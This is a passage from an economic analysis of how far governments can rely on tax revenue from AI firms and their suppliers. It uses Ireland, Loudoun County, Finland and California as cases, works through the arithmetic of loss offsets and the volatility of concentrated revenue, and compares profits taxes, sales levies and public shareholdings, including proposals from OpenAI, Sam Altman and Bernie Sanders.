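Ireland has no AI tax, but among rich countries it is probably the best example of what relying on one would be like, because American technology and drug companies book a large part of their profits there. Corporation tax brought in €32.9 billion in 2025, excluding one-off payments from a European court ruling against Apple. That was almost a third of all tax, according to *Corporation Tax* (2026), an annual analysis by Revenue, the Irish tax authority. Adding the €19.5 billion of social insurance contributions reported in Revenue's *Headline Results 2025* to the total lowers the share to a little over a quarter. Either measure is defensible, but a government that switches from the first to the second can make its dependence seem to shrink.

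Of the 84,591 companies that paid the tax, 267 paid €27 billion. The Fiscal Council (2026) calculated that the ten largest corporate groups paid 59 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the top ten in 2008. Cronin (2026), in *More concentration, more risk*, estimated that the top three paid 46 per cent in 2024. In December 2026 the Council put the top three's share for 2025 at about 43 per cent, according to Turner (2026), in *Fiscal warning*.

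These are estimates because the tax authority keeps each company's payments secret, and Cronin describes them as "much cruder than we would like". New American accounting standards and European disclosure rules now make companies publish some of the figures. The Fiscal Council's *Pre-Budget 2027 Statement* (2026) uses these figures to identify the big three as Eli Lilly, Microsoft and Apple. Eli Lilly, which makes weight-loss drugs, paid about €5.8 billion in 2025, or 18 per cent of the tax. Microsoft paid 17 per cent over two years.

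For a rough estimate of H, assume that the three largest payers contribute 18, 17 and 8 per cent, that the other seven in the top ten split 16 per cent equally, and that everyone else can be ignored. H is then about 0.07, which means Ireland's 84,591 taxpayers spread the risk about as well as 14 equal ones would. That level would not alarm a competition authority looking at a market, but it is more worrying for a budget, since Eli Lilly's payment alone came to more than 5 per cent of all Irish tax. A ministry should report the revenue it would lose without its largest payer next to the index.

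The coefficient of variation is a worse measure. Receipts were €23.8 billion in 2023, €28.1 billion in 2024 and €32.9 billion in 2025, which gives a coefficient of 0.13, all of it from growth. The total also doesn't show changes in what individual firms pay. According to Revenue, the ten groups that paid most in 2022 paid €13.6 billion that year and €11.6 billion the next, and total receipts held up because other firms paid more. Some of that drop is expected, because the firms were picked in their best year, but Cronin also found that one drug company's profits had fallen sharply. Ireland was lucky to already have another drug company that, Cronin found, had probably taken its place in the top three.

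The Council's warnings focus on the windfall, the part of the tax that Irish economic activity can't explain. It was €18.4 billion in 2025, more than half of all corporation tax and about an eighth of government revenue. The Council's August statement forecasts a €9 billion surplus for 2026. Without the windfall, there would be a deficit of €11 billion, rising to €21 billion by 2030. Losing half the windfall would wipe out the 2026 surplus. The Council's December report warns that such a loss could also make the public debt unsustainable if there were a mild downturn and spending kept growing at its recent pace.

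Ireland saves some of the money in the Future Ireland Fund, meant for the costs of an ageing population, and the Infrastructure, Climate and Nature Fund. But the state saves only one euro in every six of corporation tax, according to the Fiscal Council's *Fiscal Assessment Report* (2026). According to Turner, planned transfers for 2026 to 2030 total €71 billion, while forecast surpluses total just under €28 billion, so the government would have to borrow much of what it puts aside.

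Monthly figures can mislead in both directions. Corporation tax receipts rose to €4.9 billion in September 2026, from €1.8 billion a year earlier, because multinationals had paid early, and the Department of Finance lowered its near-term forecast even as the money came in (McNally, 2026, *Corporation tax receipts jump to €4.9bn in September as multinationals pay early*). November then brought €10.8 billion, helped by technology earnings and a higher top-up rate, the 15 per cent minimum tax on large firms (The Irish Times, 2026, *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through*). Cronin estimates that the minimum tax will raise perhaps €5 billion, spread over 2026 and 2027, so part of the latest growth is a one-time increase. November supplied 30 per cent of the tax in 2025, but the government presents its budget in October, before it knows that month's receipts.

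### Loudoun County: a tax on machines that wear out

Loudoun County in Virginia, near Washington, has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres. They supply 38 per cent of the county's general fund, its administrator said when he proposed the budget for the 2026 fiscal year (Blue Ridge Leader, *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*). Much of this comes from a tax on the equipment inside them, which is taxed at $4.15 for every $100 of assessed value, compared with $0.805 for land and buildings. Data centres now make up 71 per cent of business property in the county, according to the Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026).

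An owner owes the equipment tax whether or not it makes a profit, which should make the revenue steadier than Ireland's. But computers lose value fast, so Loudoun County needs operators to keep buying new ones. If they put off purchases with an assessed value of $1 billion, the county collects $41.5 million less a year, even if every building keeps running. Purchases are hard to predict. In 2021 the county overestimated this revenue and had to close a gap of tens of millions of dollars. Counting the owners on the tax roll would also understate the concentration, because many rent to the same few cloud companies.

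Loudoun is also becoming more dependent by choice. The 2027 budget adds 234 staff posts, while the county cuts the tax on cars to $3.09 per $100 this year and $2.94 next year, Blue Ridge Leader reported. Voters like both measures, but the tax cut raises s by shrinking the rest of the budget, and the new posts make a high s riskier because the salaries will still be due if the machines are gone.

The state of Virginia has also introduced a tax of 1.1 cents on each kilowatt-hour that data centres use, which it expects to raise up to $600 million a year, largely from Loudoun and neighbouring Prince William County, according to Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*. Some of the proceeds are to help close transport deficits in Arlington and Alexandria. If operators shut down older halls, Loudoun, the state and cities with few data centres of their own would all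 lose money at the same time. A measure that covers only one level of government would miss these combined losses.

### Finland in Nokia's years

At its height, in the decade before the iPhone, Nokia paid about a fifth of Finland's corporation tax. Corporation tax was only about a tenth of all Finnish tax, so Nokia's direct share of the total was around 2 per cent, well below Eli Lilly's in Ireland today. Finland was therefore safe by the measure s.

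Nokia's phone business then shrank until Microsoft bought it in 2014. Finland had a bad decade, and its public debt roughly doubled as a share of output between 2008 and 2015. Much of that had other causes, including the financial crisis, a declining paper industry and an ageing population. But Nokia also supported well-paid engineers and a long chain of suppliers, whose taxes were recorded as ordinary income tax and value-added tax. Only a tax-by-tax search like Cronin's in Ireland would have traced them to Nokia.

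### Firms that fail together, and records that are too short

The Herfindahl index treats ten payers as safer than three, which is true only if they don't all stumble at once. If every firm's payments are equally volatile, with a coefficient of v₁, and any two firms' payments have a correlation of ρ, then the volatility of the revenue they pay together is

v₁ × √(H + (1 − H)ρ).

Replacing the example's three payers with ten equal ones lowers H from 0.38 to 0.10. This cuts revenue volatility by about half if the firms' fortunes are unrelated, but by only 5 per cent if their correlation is 0.7. AI firms could easily be that closely correlated, since they depend on the same customers and investors. South Korea relies on two chip makers, and the second gives it less protection than the index implies.

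When one AI firm takes customers from another and the same state taxes both, the revenue gained from one offsets much of the revenue lost from the other. Ireland has a little protection of a different kind, because demand for weight-loss drugs doesn't depend on demand for cloud computing. But its three big taxpayers are all American, and Cronin warns that changes in US tax, trade and industrial policy could alter where such companies locate. He also points out that the technology firms are investing heavily in AI with no certainty that it will be profitable.

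A short record distorts the coefficient of variation more than it distorts the other measures. If the ministry in the example had calculated it at the end of year 4, with AI revenue at 20, 30, 45 and 50, it would have found 0.33 instead of 0.47. Because revenue had risen every year, it would probably have taken even that variation as good news. Its record would not yet have included the loss in year 5. Most governments with AI revenue today are in the same position.

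Ireland's budget has relied heavily on one sector before. In 2006, near the end of the property boom, several taxes depended on building and house sales, and few people added them together. By the end of 2010 the country needed a rescue from the European Union and the IMF. Seamus Coffey, who chairs the Fiscal Council, said people can see the 2006 reliance on one sector "in retrospect", according to The Irish Times' *‘Clear echoes’ of Celtic Tiger in Government’s reliance on corporation tax* (2026).

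## Estimating how far AI revenue can fall, and when

A finance ministry can get a better idea of how far AI revenue could fall in a bad year by looking at the costs of the firms that pay the tax. It can't learn this from its own receipts if they cover only good years.

### How a small fall in sales removes the profit

Suppose a firm has sales of 100. It has fixed costs of 60, such as data-centre leases, interest and most salaries, which it owes however little it sells. It also has variable costs of 20, such as electricity, which depend on how much customers use. That leaves a profit of 20, on which the US federal government would collect 4.2 in tax at its rate of 21 per cent.

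If customers buy 20 per cent less, sales fall to 80 and variable costs to 16, but the fixed costs stay at 60. Profit drops to 4 and the tax to 0.84. If sales fall by 25 per cent, they only just cover the costs, and there is nothing left to tax. The fall in sales that wipes out the profit is

profit / (sales − variable costs),

which here is 20 / 80. A travel agency that passes most of its customers' money on to hotels might have the same sales and profit, with fixed costs of 10 and variable costs of 70. After a 20 per cent fall it would still earn 14, so its tax would fall by 30 per cent instead of 80.

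In the example used above to explain the measures of dependence, the imaginary state's AI revenue fell 80 per cent in two years, from 50 billion to 10 billion. If its taxpayers had costs like the first firm's, a fall of only a fifth in their sales would have been enough to cause this.

Price cuts do more damage than lost customers. If the firm charges 20 per cent less for the same amount of work, its variable costs stay at 20 and its profit disappears. To make a profit of 20 again at the lower price, it would have to sell a third more without adding any fixed costs. AI firms often do sell more after a price cut, but they may have to rent more computers to do it.

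Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI runs on, had a year like this just before the AI boom. In the financial year to January 2023 its sales were flat at about $27 billion, because a slump in chips for gaming cancelled out growth elsewhere. Costs rose, and net profit fell by more than half, from $9.8 billion to $4.4 billion.

### Why the tax comes back later than the sales

Most countries let a company subtract past losses from later profits. In the United States a firm can carry a loss forward indefinitely and use it to cancel up to 80 per cent of its taxable profit in any year. Suppose the first firm's sales halve for two years and then recover completely:

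| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Profit | −20 | −20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Taxable profit | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Tax | 0 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 2.52 | 4.2 |

Over the first five years the state collects 4.2, the normal amount for one year, so a two-year slump has cost it four years' tax. Some countries limit these offsets more tightly. Britain, for example, lets a large company use past losses to cancel only half of its profit above £5 million. With a limit of half and the same tax rate, the firm would pay 2.1 in each of years 3 to 6. The state would get more money soon after the slump but wait longer for the tax to return to normal.

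Write-offs on equipment delay tax even when business is good. Suppose a firm earns 30 a year before the cost of equipment and spends 100 on servers that last five years. If it deducts the cost evenly, its taxable profit is 10 a year and it pays 2.1 in tax each year. But since 2025, US law has let firms deduct the full cost of servers in the year they buy them. The firm would then report a loss of 70 in the first year and pay 0, 1.26, 1.26, 1.68 and 6.3 over the five years. The total is 10.5 either way, but with the immediate deduction 60 per cent of it arrives in the last year, and the state never gets that part if the firm goes bankrupt in the fourth.

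A firm can postpone tax by buying more servers each year. When it stops expanding, the postponed tax falls due within a few years. A ministry could easily mistake the extra revenue for a rising trend, even though the firm is paying more tax because it has stopped expanding and is buying fewer chips.

### The AI firms' accounts at the end of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, which build two of the leading families of AI models, have plenty of sales and almost no profit to tax.

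| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | almost 50 per cent | about 47 per cent |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109 per cent | 15 per cent |

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's adjusted loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Adding this gives the $13.5 billion loss reported in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). If the adjusted losses of both quarters are fully deductible, they will offset $21 billion of later profit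 and cost the US Treasury about $4.4 billion in tax.

OpenAI's growth then stalled. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20 per cent below the company's own target. Two flat months are not a slump, and OpenAI says that it is "rapidly growing". But its summer growth came partly from aggressive price cuts, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The company expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, and its $130 billion in hand would last a little under three years at that rate.

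Annualised revenue is a poor basis for a tax forecast because it usually assumes that the sales of one month or quarter will continue for a year. A toy shop that multiplied its December sales by twelve would overstate its annual revenue. The figure also depends on how a firm counts revenue. In September many news outlets put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion when it was $50 billion, as Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Someone had raised OpenAI's figure to make it comparable with Anthropic's. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales of this kind. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, but a ministry that used $70 billion in its forecast would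 have overestimated OpenAI's annualised revenue by 40 per cent.

Anthropic is close to breaking even. Its filing for a stock-market listing shows a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment, according to *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026). The company had to revalue notes it had issued to investors because its shares had risen in value, as *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains of a similar charge in the first half. Such a revaluation doesn't usually count as a loss for tax, so the net loss is a poor guide to when Anthropic will start paying tax. Mowshowitz considers the company profitable because it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half. In the third quarter, though, growth slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent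 and Anthropic returned to an operating loss, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

A forecaster can learn more from Anthropic's future fixed costs than from either result. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing, with $70 billion due within twelve months. Four quarters like the last one would bring in $68 billion. Anthropic might be able to renegotiate some of these contracts or resell computing it doesn't need, and it has $131 billion in hand. But if its sales stopped growing, it would make large losses for years and could carry them forward to reduce its later tax bills.

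### The chip makers' profits depend on growth

For now, the large profits in AI go to Nvidia and the other chip makers that supply AI firms. The revenue from taxing these suppliers depends on how fast their customers are expanding, which can change faster than the use of AI does.

Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips, replaces 20,000 of them each year, and wants 30 per cent more computing. It buys 50,000. The next year its customers use the same amount of AI, so it buys only the 20,000 replacements. The chip maker's sales to it fall by 60 per cent although AI use has not fallen. With the costs of the firm in the first example, a fall of that size turns a profit of 20 into a loss of 28. If growth slows to 10 per cent instead of stopping, purchases fall to about 30,000, which is still enough to wipe out the profit.

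If chips wore out faster, sales would fall less, because customers would have to buy more replacements. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* puts the useful life of the most advanced chips at only two to three years. If the cloud company replaces 40,000 chips a year, its purchases fall by 43 per cent when growth stops, from 70,000 to 40,000. That is still enough to put the chip maker into loss, as happened in South Korea during the 2023 slump.

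Investors seem to expect trouble at one AI firm to reach its suppliers. On 4 December 2026, when news broke of OpenAI's flat revenue, Nvidia's shares fell by 8 per cent and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, fell by 12 per cent. The news may not explain all of the falls, because Nvidia's chief executive had testified at a Senate hearing the day before. Anthropic's shares hardly moved, which fits with a rival being able to pick up some of the customers that OpenAI loses.

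### California after 2000

Even while AI firms make no profit, their staff and shareholders pay income tax. California relies heavily on tax from such people, and it has already been through one technology crash.

California's personal income tax brought in about $45 billion in the budget year 2000–01 and about $33 billion in the next, a fall of roughly a quarter. Revenue didn't pass its old peak until 2005–06. The national recession was mild, but the Nasdaq, where most technology firms were listed, lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Californians reported capital gains of nearly $120 billion for 2000 and only about $33 billion for 2002.

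Gains shrink faster than share prices for the same reason that profits shrink faster than sales. An engineer with an option to buy shares at $80 makes a taxable gain of $20 a share when the price is $100. If the price falls by 20 per cent, the gain is zero and so is the tax. The same is true for an investor who bought at $80, who can also postpone the tax on any remaining gain by not selling.

In November 2025 the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature on the budget, attributed much of a surge in income tax revenue to enthusiasm for AI, which had raised share prices and technology workers' pay. The office warned that the stock market looked overheated. Despite the extra revenue, it expected a deficit of almost $18 billion in the coming budget year. A government that runs a deficit at the top of a boom is not saving any surplus for when the boom ends.

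The exposure has since grown. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November 2026 listing, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion according to Landymore, and by early December its shares were trading 45 per cent above the offer price. Staff who sell their shares will owe income tax on the proceeds, but only once. Other states with capital gains taxes are also exposed. Seven technology companies with large investments in AI make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of the largest US-listed firms, up from just over a fifth in 2022 (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*).

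### Does the money arrive when people need it?

A large fall in AI revenue would matter less if it came in years when few people needed help. AI firms earn most when their products replace a lot of paid work, so the revenue should rise and fall with the number of people who need help. This is the best argument for funding welfare from AI. Korinek and Lockwood see this kind of insurance in public shareholdings, and the argument extends it to taxes on AI profits.

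Profits and job losses need not move together, although the argument assumes they do. A simple budget shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose a state spends 60 on everything except benefits. Benefits cost 20 when AI displaces few workers and 40 when it displaces many. Other taxes bring in 70 in the first case and 60 in the second. AI revenue is 40 when the firms' profits are high and 10 when they are low.

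| Profits | Displacement | Other taxes | AI revenue | Total spending | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| High | Low | 70 | 40 | 80 | +30 |
| Low | Low | 70 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| Low | High | 60 | 10 | 100 | −30 |

The argument holds exactly in the first and third rows, and the budget balances whether AI succeeds or fails. In the second row the state has money to spare, and saving it is the only way to prepare for the situation in the fourth.

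If an ordinary tax that always raises 25 replaced AI revenue, the state would have a deficit of 15 whenever displacement is high and a surplus of 15 whenever it is low, whatever happens to AI profits. Compared with this tax, AI revenue removes the deficit in the first row and doubles it in the last. If p is the chance that profits and displacement match, the average squared gap in the budget is 900 × (1 − p) with AI revenue and 225 with the ordinary tax, so AI revenue makes the budget steadier only if p is above three quarters. Other figures would change that threshold, but a state should want good evidence that profits and displacement match closely before it relies on them doing so.

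The third row is also less safe than it looks. If AI disappoints investors, firms stop building data centres, share prices fall, and people lose their jobs in an ordinary recession. In the dot-com bust, US unemployment rose from about 4 per cent in 2000 to 6 per cent in 2003, though the internet had replaced few workers by then. A bust can therefore raise the cost of benefits in the years when AI revenue is lowest, even if everybody finds work again later.

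Timing can cause a deficit in the first row too. A worker who loses a job in March stops paying tax on wages that month and may claim a benefit in April. The firm whose software replaced the worker may have years of losses and write-offs to use up before it pays full tax on the extra profit. *Before AI gains materialize* (Bove, 2026) reports that Moody's, the credit rating agency, warned governments against treating AI as an "immediate fiscal windfall" and said falling revenue from taxes on labour could offset or exceed the gains from other taxes.

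### Cheap AI and foreign profits

The outcome in the last row of the table, many displaced workers and little AI revenue, can happen in two ways. Competition can push the price of AI down to what it costs to run, or profits can be high but go to owners in another country.

Competition is already strong. Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot give away the weights (the numbers that make a model work) of their strongest models, so anyone with enough computers can run them. By early 2026 these models led the download charts. Amazon released its own open model in the first week of December. When AI gets cheaper, more employers find it worthwhile to replace staff, so a price cut can displace more workers while lowering AI firms' profits.

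When AI gets cheaper, the businesses that use it and their customers gain, and the state can still tax some of that gain. An insurer that pays less to have its letters drafted earns more profit or charges lower premiums. The state can tax the insurer's profit, or its customers' spending if they use the savings to buy other things. A benefit fixed in money also buys more if prices fall, although recipients spend much of it on rent and food, which AI may do little to make cheaper. Cheap AI therefore does more damage to a scheme that relies on the AI firms alone than to one with a broad tax base, as long as consumption holds up.

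Foreign ownership is the larger problem for most countries, since only a few are home to leading AI firms. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* shows how much it can matter by following 2,000 simulated households through 600 periods of automation. Firms use robots alongside routine workers and AI alongside office and professional workers. The owners of the AI models charge a mark-up, set at a quarter of the value produced by the AI half of the economy, or about 13 per cent of national output.

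Where the mark-up goes depends on how much of the AI's intellectual property foreigners own. If residents own all of it, they receive the mark-up as capital income, and the state can tax them because they live in the country. Wealth inequality is higher in this case, with a Gini coefficient (0 if everyone owns the same, 1 if one person owns everything) of 0.60, compared with 0.54 under foreign ownership. If foreigners own all of it, 13 per cent of output leaves each year as licence fees, which the host's corporate tax does not cover. The foreign owner also reinvests the money in the host country and ends up with about 70 per cent of its capital.

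In a version of the simulation that adds unemployment, the rate settles at 10 to 20 per cent if new kinds of work appear about as fast as AI removes old ones. Otherwise it rises towards half the workforce. The state's net worth settles at a low level if income tax alone funds benefits, but recovers to more than twice annual output if the state adds a levy on AI revenue and a tax on the licence fees. In another version, the owner can move profits on paper to a low-tax country, and the host country's revenue falls from 7.6 to 5.3 per cent of output. In a version where competition removes the mark-up, foreign ownership falls towards zero, but the levy then raises nothing.

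These results depend on an assumed mark-up. The paper notes that the leading AI firms run at a loss and don't expect steady profits until about 2029 or 2030. The 70 per cent figure is also an extreme, because it assumes that the foreign owner spends nothing at home. An owner that instead took all its income out as goods would end up with no share of the host's capital. The main results are long-run averages, so they can't show how bad a single year might be. The simulation better supports the qualitative claim that two countries with the same machines and the same job losses can have very different budgets because of who owns the software.

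### How much profit a basic income would need

Nayebi's 2025 model, which gave the thresholds of 5.6 and 3.2 times today's productivity, asks how good AI must become before its profits can pay for a basic income. Let b be the cost of the transfer as a share of national output, Θ the share of AI profit that reaches the state, c the share of AI income that running costs use up, and a the share of output that automated capital earns before those costs. The state can pay for the transfer if

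Θ × (1 − c) × a ≥ b.

In Nayebi's model, *a* rises with AI's productivity. On the central figures, it starts at about 14 per cent and nearly triples when that productivity doubles. Nayebi fixes the share of tasks that machines can do at 42 per cent and assumes that AI creates no new jobs.

For a transfer of 11 per cent of output, with running costs at 60 per cent and the state taking a third of the profit, the condition requires a to be 83 per cent. This corresponds to the threshold of 3.2 times, and it leaves only about a sixth of national output for wages and all other income. At today's effective US tax rate of 14.5 per cent, a would have to be 190 per cent. Automated capital can't earn more than the whole of national output, so the threshold of 5.6 times can't be reached. The formula still produces that threshold because it puts no upper limit on a. With these running costs, the state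 would need at least 27.5 per cent of AI profits to fund the transfer, however productive AI became.

A smaller benefit is much more realistic. Nayebi calculates that if the state took a third of the profit, AI would need to be 1.9 times as productive to fund a transfer of 5 per cent of output. Automated capital would then earn about 38 per cent of output.

Running costs matter as much as the tax rate. If they used up 75 per cent of AI income, the state would need at least 44 per cent of the profit to pay for the larger transfer. OpenAI's adjusted costs in the third quarter were more than twice its revenue, so a tax on its profit would have raised nothing. The model also assumes that the profit comes in every year. A scheme that only just meets the threshold in an average year will fall short in about half of years, so the average has to be well above the threshold or the state has to save.

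### Signs of which case is coming

A government can't know in advance which of the four cases it will face, but some figures should move before the budget does.

The price of computing is probably the earliest sign of what will happen to profits. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), a theoretical paper on automation, concludes that computing power earns lasting rent only while usable capacity remains the bottleneck. If the hourly price of renting AI chips falls and data centres are partly idle, that rent is disappearing, even if the firms' sales are still growing. The paper recommends tracking spare capacity and rental income along with spending on automated work. The margins of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the share of users who switch to free models, would show whether the firms that sell AI are also losing pricing power.

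A finance ministry can check whether profits are going abroad by comparing what its country's businesses pay foreign AI firms with what the state collects from those firms. Nayebi suggests a more complete measure, which is all public income from AI minus AI subsidies, divided by the income that AI capital earns. If businesses spend more on AI each year while this ratio falls, the country is losing jobs to AI without receiving the profits.

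Displacement is harder to detect, because people also lose their jobs in recessions. In a recession, national output falls along with wages. If AI is replacing workers, taxes on wages should fall as a share of output while output keeps growing, and people who lose their jobs should take longer to find new ones. A change in the tax rules can also lower that share, so the ministry has to adjust for it first.

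The danger is that output grows while wage taxes and AI revenue both fall as a share of it. The ministry will see the fall in wage taxes first, because employers usually pass on the tax on wages every month, while corporation tax can arrive a year after the profit and, with loss offsets, much later. For several years, the ministry could therefore believe that AI revenue is late when it will never arrive.

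## Choosing between a profits tax, a sales levy and a public shareholding

The state can take a share of an AI firm's profits, a share of its sales, or a stake in the firm. The choice affects how late the revenue arrives and how much of it the state loses in a slump.

The firm in the earlier example has fixed costs of 60, and its sales fall from 100 in a boom to 80 in a slump. Suppose investors value it at 400 in the boom and 160 in the slump. They still pay 40 times the slump's profit because they expect some recovery.

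| | Boom | Slump | Fall, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Profit | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Market value | 400 | 160 | 60 |
| State's income from a 25 per cent profits tax | 5 | 1 | 80 |
| From a 5 per cent levy on sales | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| From a 5 per cent stake that pays out 5 per cent of its value | 1 | 0.4 | 60 |

The sales levy gives the steadiest income because sales fall least in the slump. The public shareholding brings in little even in the boom. To collect 5 from it in the boom, the state would need to own a quarter of the shares, and its income from them would then drop to 2 in the slump.

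It is also hard to get the stake's payout in cash. Dividends go to every shareholder, so a firm that paid out 5 per cent of its value would pay 20 in the boom, which is its whole profit, and 8 in the slump, which is twice its profit. Few firms would do that. A public fund that spends 5 per cent of its value a year would have to sell shares to cover the gap between its dividends and its spending, and in the slump it would get 40 per cent of the boom price for them.

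### Who bears each claim

Shareholders bear most of a profits tax, at least at first. If the profit is rent, the firm has no reason to raise its prices, because the price that earned the most before tax still earns the most after it. The effect on investment depends on the deductions. If a firm can deduct the full cost of its servers at once, a 25 per cent tax makes the state something like a silent partner: it pays a quarter of the cost through a lower tax bill and takes a quarter of the earnings. A firm with no other profits has to wait to use the deduction, so the state pays its share late.

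A sales levy raises prices more than a profits tax does. Suppose an AI service costs 96 to provide and sells for 100. A 25 per cent profits tax takes 1 of the profit of 4, and the firm keeps the service going. A 5 per cent levy takes 5, which is more than the profit, so the firm has to raise the price or close the service. Its competitors owe the levy too, so they can all raise prices, and customers pay most of it. The firms can't pass it on to customers who are ready to run a free model on their own computers.

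The levy gives the state steady revenue because the firm absorbs the swing in profits. It takes a quarter of the firm's profit in the boom and the entire remaining profit of 4 in the slump. A firm left with no profit would probably cut investment or jobs when the economy is already weak.

Existing shareholders bear the burden of a compulsory or donated stake, because they own a smaller part of the same company afterwards. The stake costs the firm no cash and gives it no reason to raise prices. Whether it discourages investment depends on whether investors believe that the state will take shares only once. If they do, they can ignore it when they decide on the next data centre.

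### Firms without profits, and firms that can move

Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 show how differently the three options treat a firm that makes a loss. The firm had an operating loss of $567 million, so a profits tax would have raised nothing. A 5 per cent levy on its revenue would have raised about $850 million and more than doubled the loss. At the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 5 per cent stake would have been worth $75 billion. Spending 5 per cent of that a year would have provided about $940 million a quarter, but the state would have had to sell shares to raise it. By early December the stake would have been worth $109 billion, and a minister could easily have mistaken that unrealised gain for income.

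Profits are the easiest of the three to move between countries. An OECD plan known as Pillar One would give some of the tax back to the countries where the customers are. As Windfall Trust explains, each country could tax its share of one quarter of the profit above 10 per cent of sales. For the example firm in the boom, that quarter is 2.5. A country with a tenth of the customers could tax a profit of 0.25, which at a rate of 25 per cent would raise 0.06. A 5 per cent levy on sales to the same customers would raise 0.5. In the slump the firm's margin is only 5 per cent, so the country would get nothing under Pillar One but would still collect 0.4 from the levy. The plan has stalled, mainly over American objections.

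A firm can't escape a levy on sales to local customers by moving, but a large AI power can still put pressure on the country that imposes the levy. Irwin and colleagues take this objection seriously.

A state that owns shares in the parent company owns part of its profits wherever they are booked. But a government can compel only companies within its reach to issue shares, so most countries would have to buy them on the market. If a state borrowed 20 to buy shares in a boom and their value fell to 8 in a slump, it would still owe the 20.

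### OpenAI's fund and Altman's 5 per cent

OpenAI published its proposal for a Public Wealth Fund on 6 April 2026. The fund would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, invest in both AI companies and the firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens (quoted in full in Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out together where the first money would come from. It twice mentions sharing in the "upside" but doesn't discuss a fall in share prices, although investing beyond AI companies would soften one. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI also asks for higher capital gains tax on top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, according to The Decoder, so it already favours combining taxes with a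 public shareholding.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier suggested a yearly tax of 2.5 per cent of market value on large companies, payable in shares. The example firm would hand over shares worth 10 in the boom and 4 in the slump. If the fund never sold any shares, it would own about 22 per cent of each company after ten years and about half after 28 years.

His offer in the summer was much smaller. OpenAI might give the US government 5 per cent of its shares, and other AI companies would do the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), which described the talks as very preliminary. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, and Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would join, according to Tom's Hardware. Spending 5 per cent of the stake's value each year would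 give each American about $6 a year.

The Fulcrum, an American opinion site, describes a larger version in which the Treasury receives $800 billion in shares and sells them over ten years. That sum is plausible if every large AI company gives 5 per cent of its shares, which implies a combined value of $16 trillion. The sales would pay about $235 a person each year, before any change in share prices. A pension system could not rely on payments that end after ten years, but they might fund retraining for that long.

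Nobody had agreed to anything by the autumn. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), a critical essay from October, cites a Washington Sun report that Altman had privately rejected the plan. President Trump told TIME that month, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

### Sanders's half

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It covers any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI models, AI data centres, the chips and equipment for them, or advanced robotics. Each company would have to issue new shares until the Treasury held half of all its shares. A company that also has other businesses would have 90 days to separate them.

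The bill also taxes later share issues, although his office calls it a one-time tax. Whenever a company issues shares to investors or staff, it must give the fund an equal number free. Suppose a company worth 400, half of it already in the fund, raises 20 from new investors. The company is now worth 420, of which the fund owns 210, the new investors own 20, and the original private owners have 190 instead of 200. Raising a dollar this way costs the original owners 50 cents, so companies would prefer to borrow, which adds to the fixed costs that make profits so fragile. A founder whose company is approaching $200 million in sales would also have a reason to stay below that threshold, because passing it would mean losing half the company.

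Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates the fund's value "at current valuations" and says a 5 per cent dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The bill only authorises Congress to spend up to 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, so Congress would have to vote for the money, although some news reports describe the payout as compulsory. The bill also bars any payment that would require the fund to sell its shares.

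That leaves dividends, which Sanders told reporters would supply the money. He conceded that many AI firms make no profit (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Paying out 5 per cent of the public's $7 trillion stake each year would take $350 billion. Private shareholders own the other half of each company and would receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total.

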